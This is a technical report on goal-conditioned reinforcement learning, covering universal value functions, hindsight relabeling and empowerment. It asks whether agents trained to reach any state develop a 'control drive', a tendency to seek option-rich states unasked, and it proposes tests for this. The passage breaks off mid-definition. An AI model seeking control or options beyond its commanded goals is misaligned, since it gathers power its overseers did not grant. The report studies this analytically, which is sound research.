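# Universal value functions and hindsight goal relabeling: does learning to reach any state create a drive for control?

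## Training an agent on goals instead of a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Usually a designer fixes one reward for one task, such as the score in a game. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a goal along with its view of the world, tries to reach that goal, and receives a different one next time. The goals may cover every situation the agent could be in. A universal value function is a single learned function that estimates how well the agent can reach any of these goals from any situation. Training often adds hindsight relabeling, which treats situations the agent happened to reach as if they had been its goals.

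Training an agent on goals is appealing because people can then direct one agent to many jobs instead of training a separate agent for each. The training doesn't mark any place as better than another, but some places are better starting points for almost any goal. An agent that has learned to get everywhere might come to favor those places, or it might have no preference for them.

### States, rewards and values

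A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The state, s, is the cell the robot occupies. Its two actions are a step left and a step right. After each action, a, the environment puts the robot in a new state and returns a numerical reward, r. The robot's task is to reach cell 5, so entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy here is "always step right". Researchers call such a set-up a Markov decision process when the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance.

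The agent multiplies each future reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and adds up the results, so later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. It is also equivalent to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step.

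The value V(s) of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on. If γ = 0.9 and the robot acts well, cell 4 has value 1, cell 3 has 0.9, cell 2 has 0.81 and cell 1 has 0.729. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and then acts well. In cell 3, a step right is worth 0.9 and a step left is worth 0.729, because the robot then has to come back. An agent that knows the action values doesn't need a map, because it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

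Cell 3 itself pays nothing. Its value of 0.9 comes entirely from what lies beyond it.

Values obey a simple consistency rule, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is an average over chance outcomes. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that follows. In 1989, Christopher Watkins turned this equation into a learning rule called Q-learning. After every step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a small fraction of the way toward r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). Watkins showed that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and certain other conditions hold.

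The rule uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. A robot that wanders the corridor at random can therefore still learn the value of heading straight for cell 5. Learning about one way of behaving from experience gathered while behaving in another is called off-policy learning. Goal-conditioned training relies on it because an agent can pursue only one goal at a time and would otherwise need fresh experience for each goal.

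### A reward for every goal

To train the robot on goals instead of a task, we can keep the corridor and the actions the same and replace the single reward with five, one for each goal. The reward for goal g is 1 when the robot enters cell g and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a pseudo-reward because it comes from a chosen goal and replaces the outside task's reward. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) pairs it with a pseudo-discount that drops to zero at the goal, so later rewards don't count even though the robot may keep moving. The value function now takes two inputs, the state s and the goal g. Under this pseudo-reward, V(s, g) is roughly the discounted probability that an agent trying to get from s to g will succeed.

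A goal doesn't have to be a complete state. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) point out that people often want something more abstract, such as clean dishes. Many states would satisfy that goal, and one state may satisfy several goals.

"Reaching" a goal is ambiguous. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of the pseudo-reward. The first rewards the agent on every visit to the goal, indefinitely. The second rewards it only if it is at the goal at one exact moment, and the third rewards it once, for arriving within a time window. The paper proves that the best policy can differ between the three in the same environment. For example, an agent on the wrong side of a river can jump, which is quick but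 usually fails, or walk round by the bridge, which is slow but reliable. The right choice depends on how the pseudo-reward treats late arrival, so anyone who reports what a goal-trained agent prefers should also report which pseudo-reward it was trained on.

### From Kaelbling to universal value functions

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea of one agent for many goals to Leslie Kaelbling. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the example of a delivery robot that takes orders. DG-learning uses no reward. The agent keeps a table of DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to reach goal g if it takes action a in state s, and picks the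 action with the smallest entry.

The method learned quickly because after each step the agent updated its estimate for every possible goal, including those it was not pursuing. Matthews and colleagues compare this to walking to the supermarket, passing the dentist on the way, and so also learning how to get to the dentist. Kaelbling reported that DG-learning with these updates handled changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning. However, the table grows with the square of the number of states, which rules the method out for anything much bigger than a toy world.

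*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea to a physical robot. It ran many small learners, called demons, in parallel. Each had its own pseudo-reward, and all learned from the same stream of experience. In one experiment the robot spun in place for 100,000 steps, just under three hours, choosing at random between turning left, turning right and stopping. From this experience, eight demons each learned to maximize a different sensor reading. When the demon for a proximity sensor in the tail controlled the robot, it turned to the angle where that sensor read highest and stopped. Under the wheel-speed demon, it spun continuously. One demon learning from its own behavior needed about 25,000 steps, so the eight together took four times as much experience as one. In another experiment, a demon learned to steer straight for a light from eight and a half hours of random driving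 around a pen.

Each demon still learned separately, so a thousand goals required a thousand demons, and none of them helped with a new goal. Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate demons with one function approximator, V(s, g), that takes the goal as an input, and described the result as an "infinite Horde". Because similar goals have similar values, the approximator can make estimates for goals it has never trained on. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it only on goals in three of the rooms and then tested it on goals in the fourth. Its behavior there earned a modest score of about 24%, on a scale where random movement scores 0% and perfect behavior 100%.

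A policy can also take the goal as an input, and is then called a goal-conditioned policy. Matthews and colleagues call acting toward a goal "commanding" it, so the commanded goal is the one the agent had when it acted.

### Three things "drive" could mean

An ordinary agent's purpose can be read from its reward. The delivery robot has a purpose while someone gives it a destination, but it is much less clear what purpose, if any, remains when nobody does. Schaul and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of where goals come from. In the usual theoretical set-up, goals are drawn uniformly at random, so no state counts for more than any other over the whole of training.

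The values still differ between states. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the average of V(s, g) over the four cells the robot is not in is 0.95 from cell 3 and 0.86 from cell 1. The robot gets no extra reward for standing in the middle, and the difference comes purely from the shape of the corridor. A well-trained universal value function contains this difference, and anyone with access to the function can compute it. The word "drive" tends to blur the difference itself with the separate question of whether the robot acts on it.

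In the weakest sense, a drive is just the ability to reach goals. The robot can get to any cell, and Sutton's demons could together maximize the reading of any of eight sensors. But we can't infer from this ability where the robot will go if left to itself.

People also use "control" to mean responsiveness to commands, where changing the goal changes the behavior. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the early 1990s, built this into the reward. A manager program set sub-goals for a sub-manager and trained it to obey by rewarding it for meeting them, even when a sub-goal was a mistake and didn't help with the manager's own goal. The sub-manager got no reward for serving the manager's goal in some other way. An agent can be responsive without being able to do what it is told. For example, a robot that goes left when told "cell 5" and right when told "cell 1" responds to both commands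 but doesn't carry out either one.

The remaining sense is an agent's preference for states from which it can reach many others. This sense is the worrying one, because an agent with such a preference would collect options nobody asked for. In this report, "control drive" means only a tendency to seek such states when no commanded goal calls for it. The condition about goals is needed because a robot going from cell 1 to cell 5 passes through cell 3 every time, which is not evidence that it prefers cell 3.

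### Three working tests

There is no standard test for a control drive in this sense. To sort the evidence, this report derives three working tests from the definition, listed below, and none of them comes from a paper.

The simplest test for a control drive is to remove the goal and watch where the agent goes. A robot with such a drive would walk to cell 3 and wait. This is awkward in practice because a goal-conditioned network requires a goal input, and a row of zeros may be the coordinates of a real place. Random goals cause a different problem, because a robot moving between random cells crosses the middle more often than the ends even if it has no preference for the middle. A fair test compares the time the robot spends in the middle with the time it would spend there from moving between random goals alone.

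Another test is to command a goal that the agent cannot reach, such as a sixth cell behind a solid wall at the right-hand end. The true value of that goal is zero from every cell, so the pseudo-reward gives no reason to prefer any action, and something else must determine what the agent does. If the agent presses against the wall in cell 5, it is probably treating the goal like its reachable neighbors. If it moves back to cell 3, the middle cell, that could be a sign of a drive for control.

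The hardest test is to train the agent further on a new task whose reward opposes the tendency. Suppose the robot is now rewarded for staying in cell 1. If it keeps drifting back toward the middle and loses reward as a result, the tendency has outlasted the goals that produced it. Any network keeps some of its old behavior for a while after the task changes, so the tendency should count only if it persists after the agent has had ample experience of the new reward, and how much is ample is a judgment call.

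Three views of goal-conditioned training predict different results. The first is that learning to reach any state already is learning to seek control. Its best support is a proof by Modirshanechi and colleagues that doing well at commanded goals amounts to maximizing goal sensitivity, which is how strongly the agent's future depends on which goal it is commanded to reach. The opposing view is that the agent gains an ability but no preference. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that learning skills is not the same as seeking states of high empowerment, where the agent's choices carry the most information into its future, and they train a second policy to do the seeking. The third view is that the agent comes to value states as ends because they served as means to many goals, and keeps valuing them after they stop being useful.

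## How universal value functions and hindsight relabeling work

The three views disagree about what lasting effect goal-conditioned training has on an agent, so it matters what the training computes and where its examples come from.

### A value for every state and goal

For a step in which action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the pseudo-reward and pseudo-discount that Schaul and colleagues use are:

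R(s, a, s′, g) = 1 if s′ = g, otherwise 0

γ(s′, g) = 0 if s′ = g, otherwise γ

The values then follow from the Bellman equation, with the goal as an extra input:

Q(s, a, g) = E[ R(s, a, s′, g) + γ(s′, g) · V(s′, g) ]

V(s, g) = max Q(s, a, g), over the available actions a

Reaching the goal is worth 1 whether it is a dead end or a junction with ten exits, so the agent gets no extra credit for ending up somewhere useful.

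In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the true value for a robot d steps from its goal is 0.9^(d−1). The table shows these values, with dashes where the robot is already at its goal and the episode is over.

| Robot in | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.86 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Cell 3 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
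| Cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.93 |
| Cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 0.86 |

Each goal's column is an ordinary value function for that goal. The goal stays fixed during an episode, so the robot only compares numbers within one column. If its goal is cell 5, the values rise steadily from 0.729 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 4, and cell 3 is just a cell the robot passes through. The averages on the right don't affect training or the robot's choice of actions.

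### Building and training the network

A robot with a camera can't use a table like this, so a neural network has to estimate the entries. The most direct design joins the descriptions of the state and the goal into one input and outputs a value. Schaul and colleagues call this the concatenated architecture.

Their two-stream alternative uses one network to turn the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and another to turn the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). A simple function then combines the two lists into a value, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products (the dot product). If goals are states, the two networks can share their early layers. If the agent can also retrace every move, as in the corridor, getting from s to g is as easy as getting from g to s, and one network can produce both lists.

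The two-stream design also allows training in two stages. The first stage uses only the known values, laid out in a table like the one above. It finds a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list reproduces the entry where they meet. In the second stage, the state network learns to produce the row lists from the states, and the goal network learns to produce the column lists from the goals. In a two-room grid world with deadly lava blocks, training in two stages was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once.

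The lists can be very short. In a maze of four rooms, a few numbers per state were enough for practically optimal behavior, though the estimated values kept improving as the lists grew longer. With three numbers per state, two appeared to encode which room a cell was in, and the third seemed to separate the inside of a room from its corners. Cells inside a room are generally closer to everything else than corner cells are, so the third number probably measures, in part, how well placed a cell is. The network wasn't trained to produce this measure, which emerged from compressing the table. A control drive could build on such a quantity, but its presence doesn't show that the agent prefers well-placed cells, because the agent also needs it to estimate distances to ordinary goals.

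When Schaul and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the goals in a single lava room, its estimates for the other half were good enough to act on. The test with the fourth room was harder, because the network had trained on that room's cells as states but never as goals. The shared layers carried over some of what it had learned.

In these tests the researchers supplied the correct values, but a reinforcement learning agent has to learn them from experience. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, 150 separate learners of the kind used in Horde each learned to reach one of the pellets on the screen. A universal value function trained on the estimates of 29 of them produced value maps similar to the learners' own for pellets outside that group.

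The other way is to apply Q-learning directly to stored steps, pairing each with a random goal. This tended to be unstable, so the researchers made the network output γ raised to the power of a learned distance between state and goal. This is nearly the corridor formula, which uses a count of steps instead. The network generalized well once training covered about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, though its behavior was still imperfect.

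### Replaying failures with a different goal

An untrained agent usually learns little from pursuing a random goal. In a large world, it almost never reaches the goal, so almost every reward it sees is the same. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy and illustrated it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, and the player can learn from that.

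The method works with any off-policy algorithm and has four steps:

1. The agent receives a goal, acts for one episode, and stores every step in a memory called a replay buffer. Each entry holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the commanded goal.
2. The algorithm picks one or more achieved goals, for example the goal that the last state of the episode satisfies.
3. It stores each step again with the achieved goal in place of the commanded one, and recomputes the reward for that goal.
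4. It draws a random batch from the buffer, which now mixes original and relabeled steps, and updates the value function in the usual way.

The agent can reuse its steps like this because the goal affects only which actions it chooses. A step to the right from cell 2 leads to cell 3 whatever the goal was.

Suppose the robot's value estimates all start at 0 and an episode lasts at most four steps. The robot starts in cell 1, and its goal is cell 5. It steps right, left, right and right, and the episode ends in cell 3. With cell 5 as the goal, every step gives a reward of 0 and leads to a cell with an estimated value of 0, so the robot learns nothing.

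Now the algorithm relabels the episode with cell 3 as the goal. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each update completely replaces the old estimate and that the algorithm goes through the four steps in order twice.

| Step | Estimate after the first pass | Estimate after the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Left, from cell 2 to cell 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
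| Right, from cell 1 to cell 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Right, from cell 2 to cell 3 | 1 | 1 |

After two passes, V(1, 3) is 0.9 and V(2, 3) is 1, matching the table of true values. The robot has also learned that the step back to cell 1 was a mistake, worth only 0.81 compared with 1 for a step to the right. Q-learning is off-policy, so the robot doesn't just copy what it did, even though the relabeled episode counts as a success.

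The robot has not yet learned how to reach cells 4 and 5. A network might generalize from cell 3 to cell 4 and favor stepping right. Even without that generalization, the robot can now reach cell 3 when that is its goal, and from there it is more likely to stumble into cell 4, which then becomes an achieved goal too. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this as an implicit curriculum, because the relabeled goals start easy and become harder as the agent improves. The corridor has no chance events, but where chance affects the outcome, relabeling can bias the estimates, as a later section discusses.

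Relabeling also changes which goals the agent practices. The designer may draw commanded goals uniformly, but achieved goals come from wherever the agent goes. A robot that often passes through cell 3, the middle of the corridor, collects many examples in which cell 3 is the goal. These examples make its estimates in the column for goal 3 more accurate, so it gets better at going to cell 3 when told to. The extra practice doesn't raise the values in the row for cell 3, which describe how good it is to be there.

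### The original experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues used a string of n bits to show how badly ordinary learning can fail. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting string into a random target string. The reward is −1 for every step on which the string doesn't match the target. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With hindsight relabeling, it easily solved up to 50 bits.

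A string of 13 bits has 8,192 possible settings, and a string of 50 bits has about a quadrillion, too many for an agent to search even if it is driven by curiosity. Relabeling helps because it treats the final string of each episode as the target, so every episode becomes an example of reaching a target. From these examples, the network can learn that flipping a mismatched bit brings the string closer to any target.

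In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm with a two-fingered gripper had three tasks: push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a spot out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it at a point in the air. DDPG, an off-policy learning algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the three on its own. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight relabeling, it solved all three almost perfectly.

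Relabeling helped the arm learn even when the researchers used the same goal in every episode, but it learned faster when the goals varied. When the researchers rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to the target, it failed at all three tasks, with or without relabeling. In some runs it learned not to touch the box at all, because pushing it in the wrong direction reduced its reward.

The researchers then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, which had to estimate the box's position from a camera image. The policy succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with small random errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

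They also compared four ways of choosing the achieved goals. In the corridor episode above, the robot occupied cells 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The table's last column lists the cells that each strategy could use to relabel the third step, from cell 1 to cell 2.

| Strategy | Where the new goals come from | Goals for the third step |
|---|---|---|
| "Final" | The last state of the episode | 3 |
| "Future" | Random states later in the same episode | 2 or 3 |
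| "Episode" | Random states from anywhere in the same episode | 1, 2 or 3 |
| "Random" | Random states from the whole of training so far | Any cell visited so far |

All the strategies except "random" solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. "Future" did best overall and was the only one that nearly mastered sliding. A goal that the agent reached soon after a step shows what that step was useful for, whereas a goal from another episode may be unrelated to it. "Future" worked best with four or eight relabeled copies of each step. Using more than eight reduced performance because too little of the buffer then concerned the goals that the researchers had set.

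### Newer methods

The field's standard tools come from work done in 2015 and 2017, and researchers have since changed nearly every part of them. Some of these changes affect what we can expect a goal-trained agent to learn about its surroundings.

Hindsight replay updates values for a handful of goals per step, while Kaelbling's original method updated them for every goal. Matthews and colleagues brought back all-goals updates with Learning Everything all at Once (LEO). Its network takes only the state, not the goal, as input and outputs a value for every combination of action and goal, so one pass can update them all. The update doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing.

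LEO was tested on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through dungeon levels. The test used 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. LEO ran only 34% slower than training on one goal per step. Relabeling every step with all 512 goals in the old way was 264 times slower than LEO.

On the full game, hindsight relabeling improved the underlying algorithm only slightly, while LEO improved it a good deal. But LEO often did worse than simpler methods on easy goals, probably because it has to spread its computation over all 512 goals even when only one is requested. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained a second network alongside it that takes the goal as an input. When the goal was to collect a piece of coal in a smaller version of the game, LEO found a poor solution early on, which gave the second network enough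 successes to learn a strong one. When trained alone, that network never achieved the goal.

After a billion steps in the full game, one version of this combined method collected wood on every attempt, made a stone pickaxe on 87% of attempts, and collected coal on 57%. It reached the first dungeon level below the surface on 20% of attempts, found a diamond on about 1%, and never made an iron pickaxe. It never achieved many of the 512 goals. Current agents therefore come close to learning to reach any state in small worlds but fall far short in large ones, and arguments that assume a perfect goal-reacher need to allow for this.

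A different line of work changes what counts as a goal. Methods that learn from recorded robot data usually treat each later state as an exact goal, so the robot succeeds only if it reproduces the entire state. If the task is to move a cube, the arm must also match the recorded joint angles and gripper position. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) start from the observation that an agent that reaches a state has also reached every set of states that contains it. In a row of cells, a robot that reaches cell 3 has achieved "cell 3", "cell 3 or 4" and "anywhere except the ends".

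The method adds a second input, a binary mask that marks which parts of the state matter. During training, it pairs each relabeled state with a random mask. The average success rate across five learning algorithms and a set of manipulation tasks rose from 24.5% with exact goals to 55.0% with masks. Training on a definition of success that the researchers wrote in advance for each task gave 60.6%. In a simple maze, where the state contains nothing irrelevant, all three approaches scored about 47%.

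This flexibility lowered success on a maze task with a four-legged robot, from 82% to 54% with one of the five algorithms and from 61% to 30% with another. Still, a user can tell a single trained network to match the cube's position, its rotation or the gripper's position by changing the row of ones and zeros. Such an agent has a far larger set of goals than one trained on exact states, so any claim about how well placed a state is "on average" depends on which sets of states count as goals and how often each comes up.

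In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to use experience that ordinary relabeling leaves unused. If the agent has never reached goal g from state s, its history contains no successful action to copy. They therefore also push the policy toward a mixture of the actions it would take for other goals visited in the same episode. As a side effect, this can push the agent toward the center. Suppose the robot has visited all five cells and is now in cell 2, with cell 1 as its goal. Three of the four other cells lie to its right, so the mixture leans right, toward the middle and away from the goal. The main training objective should normally outweigh this weak push, but an experimenter who saw the robot drift toward the center could easily mistake this effect of the learning method for a drive.

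The largest recent gains in performance came from much deeper networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a two-stream network without computing pseudo-rewards. One stream encodes a state and an action, and the other encodes a goal. Training moves the two encodings closer if the goal is a state that came later in the same episode, and further apart if it comes from a different episode. Relabeling is built in because every later state serves as a goal for the steps before it.

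Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. When Wang and colleagues went from 4 layers to 64, a simulated humanoid went from spending about 13 of every 1,000 steps near its goal to spending 649. The count rose from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and from 308 to 762 for an arm pushing an object. Performance often jumped at particular depths. At 256 layers the humanoid began to vault over a maze wall that it could have walked around, according to Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*. The team tested networks with up to 1,024 layers, and the paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS.

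Two standard algorithms with hindsight replay gained nothing from going beyond four layers, so depth alone is not the explanation. Even the contrastive method gained little from depth when it learned from a fixed dataset and couldn't explore.

The deep networks also learned more accurate values. In a maze where the robot must first move away from its goal to get around a wall, the 4-layer network rated positions by their straight-line distance to the goal, as if the wall weren't there, while the 64-layer network gave high values along the actual route. A shallow network can therefore be badly wrong about which states make a goal easy to reach. If an agent with such a network shows no preference for states with many options, it may be failing to identify those states, so experiments on small networks can't rule out a control drive in larger ones.

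### What people have to supply

Hindsight relabeling needs a map that gives, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. The algorithm must also be able to compute the reward for that goal. In the corridor the map is trivial, because each cell is its own goal. For the robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues decided before any learning started that only the object's position mattered, not the arm's, so the map extracts the object's position from the full state and uses it as the goal.

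For many tasks no such map exists. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots that follow written instructions, where the robot's sensor readings don't show which instruction it has just carried out. If a robot that should have put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape in it, someone has to recognize that it has carried out the instruction "put the tape in the bowl". They used a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in images and text, to write a fitting instruction from a video of each failure. The model could also label a video as showing nothing meaningful, and the method worked less well without that option.

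On a physical arm, training with relabeling raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the same training without relabeling. In a simulated kitchen, the robot learned to close a microwave partly from failed attempts that the model had relabeled as opening it.

Researchers have also applied hindsight relabeling to language models. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels a model's wrong answer with the result its steps actually led to, which turns a failed solution into a correct solution to a different problem. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) lists several other systems that relabel the failed runs of language-model agents in a similar way. In all of these cases, what the agent learns it has achieved depends on the person or program that writes the labels.

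Someone also has to pick the commanded goals, and that choice can determine whether training works. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first couldn't train the arm to lift a box to a point in the air, so they started half the episodes with the box already in its grip. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets lay on the table. Matthews and colleagues used only goals that the agent had already achieved, because otherwise it would have spent many episodes on goals that were far too hard for it. Neither method gives the agent a way to choose a goal once training is over. This matters most to the view that the agent gains an ability but no preference.

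## The view that learning to reach any state is learning to seek control

An agent that can reach any state on command has a great deal of control over its surroundings. The stronger view examined here is that getting better at reaching commanded goals and gaining control are the same process, so an agent trained to reach goals seeks control even if no one intended it to. Judging this view requires a measure of control defined without reference to goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one in *Empowerment* in 2005, ten years before universal value functions were introduced.

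### Control measured in bits

Klyubin and colleagues started from things that living creatures pursue. More sugar helps a bacterium, higher status helps a chimpanzee, and more money helps a person, in each case by giving them more options. Players of the board game Othello had similarly noticed that the player with more available moves is usually better off.

Counting actions is too crude, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a measure from the theory of communication. They treated the agent's actions as a message it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message it receives. Empowerment is the most information that such a message can carry:

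Empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is what the agent senses at the end. H(S′) is the uncertainty about this outcome, in bits, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. Their difference, I(A; S′), is the mutual information between the actions and the outcome.

Suppose a robot chooses left or right at each of three forks in a row and ends up in one of eight rooms. Its choices fully determine the room, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all eight rooms are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. If all the paths led to the same room, the robot's empowerment would be zero. If the last fork sent the robot left or right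 at random, it could still end up in any of the eight rooms, but its empowerment would drop to 2 bits because it would control only the first two turns.

### From a measure to a motive

The claim that agents seek empowerment is a separate hypothesis, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how a corkscrew would affect their lives. Salge and colleagues think that people value being prepared, and that empowerment measures preparedness. Their behavioral hypothesis is that evolution has produced organisms that, without specific goals, behave as if maximizing their empowerment. For AI, they propose that empowerment can serve as a task-independent motivation, producing behavior that helps with a range of goals.

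This is very close to a control drive, which is also a tendency that appears when no goal requires it. The words "as if" also matter because, in the weak form of the hypothesis, the organism never calculates its empowerment. An agent whose reward does not include control could therefore still fit the description.

Salge and colleagues say that the evidence for their hypotheses is not conclusive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites some of this evidence, from experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

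Other evidence comes from calculating which states have high empowerment. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) calculated it for a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, where a passenger waits at one of four landmarks to be taken to another. Looking three actions ahead, they found empowerment between about 2.2 and 4 bits in the states they plotted. It was generally high in the center and low in the corners. It also rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. A taxi driver would have to visit both the passenger and the destination, but the calculation used no reward. Empowerment rose at the destination partly because, in the simulation, dropping off the passenger moves the taxi back to the center and starts a new job, which counts as an extra outcome the taxi can bring about.

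Maximizing empowerment can also keep an agent from being useful. Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent won't go to a state that somebody wants it to reach if that state has low empowerment, such as a dead end. A goal-trained agent goes to dead ends whenever someone tells it to. So if goal-reaching is a form of control-seeking, it can't consist only of heading for the states with the most options.

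### Goal-reaching as a guessing game

The mathematical link between reaching goals and empowerment begins with defining empowerment over skills instead of fixed sequences of actions. A skill is a whole policy, so it can react to events along the way. Empowerment is then the maximum mutual information between the choice of skill and the final state. For a goal-conditioned agent, each commanded goal selects a skill.

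Imagine an observer who sees where the robot ended up and has to guess which goal it had. If the observer can usually tell, the goals must be carrying a lot of information into the robot's future. Any particular method of guessing gives a lower limit on that information, because a better method might extract more. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that ordinary goal-conditioned learning corresponds to one very simple method, which is to guess that the goal was close to where the robot ended up:

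Empowerment ≥ H(g) + E[ log q(g | s′) ], where q is a bell curve centered on the final state s′

The logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from its center. Increasing the right-hand side therefore means making the robot finish closer to its goal, which is also what a goal-reaching reward does. Because the two kinds of learning share this objective, Choi and colleagues could also apply hindsight relabeling to methods that maximize mutual information directly.

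A lower limit can be far below the true value. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (Levy, Rammohan and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the gap to goal regions chosen by hand. The agent learns fewer skills than it could if the region is too small, and if it is too large, many goals are out of reach and the skills for them become redundant. Levy and colleagues therefore let the agent learn its own goal region. The agent repeatedly practices reaching goals in and just around the current region, then redraws the region to cover as much as it can reliably reach. With four stacked levels of skills, a simulated four-legged robot learned to cover an area more than a hundred times as large as earlier methods had.

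That system does seek more control, because its designers added a term that rewards a larger goal region. Ordinary goal-conditioned training has no such term, so the result doesn't show that learning to reach goals is enough to make a system seek control.

### Three criteria for reaching a goal

The bound that Choi and colleagues used measures the robot's performance by its final state. Other set-ups use different criteria, and many fit one of the three versions of the pseudo-reward that Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish. The table gives the exact criteria, where T is the step on which the agent first reaches the goal and K is a deadline.

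| Criterion | Reward for goal g | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | 1 − γ on every visit, discounted by γ per step | The chance of being at g at a random future moment, with sooner moments more likely |
| Exact timing | 1 for being at g on step K | The chance of being at g on step K |
| Opportunity window | γ^(T−1) for arriving on step T, if T is no later than K | The chance of arriving in time, with late arrivals counting for less |

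A numerical version of the river example shows how these can conflict. The agent has an 8% chance of success if it jumps immediately and a 10% chance if it first takes one step along the bank. It can also walk over the bridge, which takes three steps and always works. Falling in the water and reaching the other side are both permanent. With γ = 0.5 and K = 2, the plans score as follows.

| Plan | Persistent goal | Exact timing | Opportunity window |
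|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | **0.08** |
| Take a step, then jump | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.05 |
| Walk over the bridge | **0.25** | 0 | 0 |

Each criterion favors a different plan. The bridge is best only if the goal persists after the deadline. Exact timing does not reward speed, so the agent takes the extra step to improve its odds. The opportunity window discounts later arrivals, which makes the immediate jump better.

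The conflict requires randomness. In a deterministic world, the shortest path is best under both the persistent goal and the opportunity window. If the agent can also wait in place and the window has no discounting, a single policy can be best for both the window and exact timing. This is why the difference doesn't appear in a simple corridor.

Common methods fall under different criteria. Contrastive learning assumes a persistent goal. Hindsight replay that relabels each episode with its final state is closest to exact timing. For universal value functions, Schaul and colleagues used a pseudo-reward given once, on arrival, which makes it an opportunity window without a deadline.

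### Goal sensitivity

What the three criteria share, according to Modirshanechi and colleagues, is that a good agent has high goal sensitivity, which they define as a difference between two averages. Write J(g | g′) for the score on goal g of an agent that was told to reach g′. Then, from a given starting state:

C = average of J(g | g) − average of J(g | g′)

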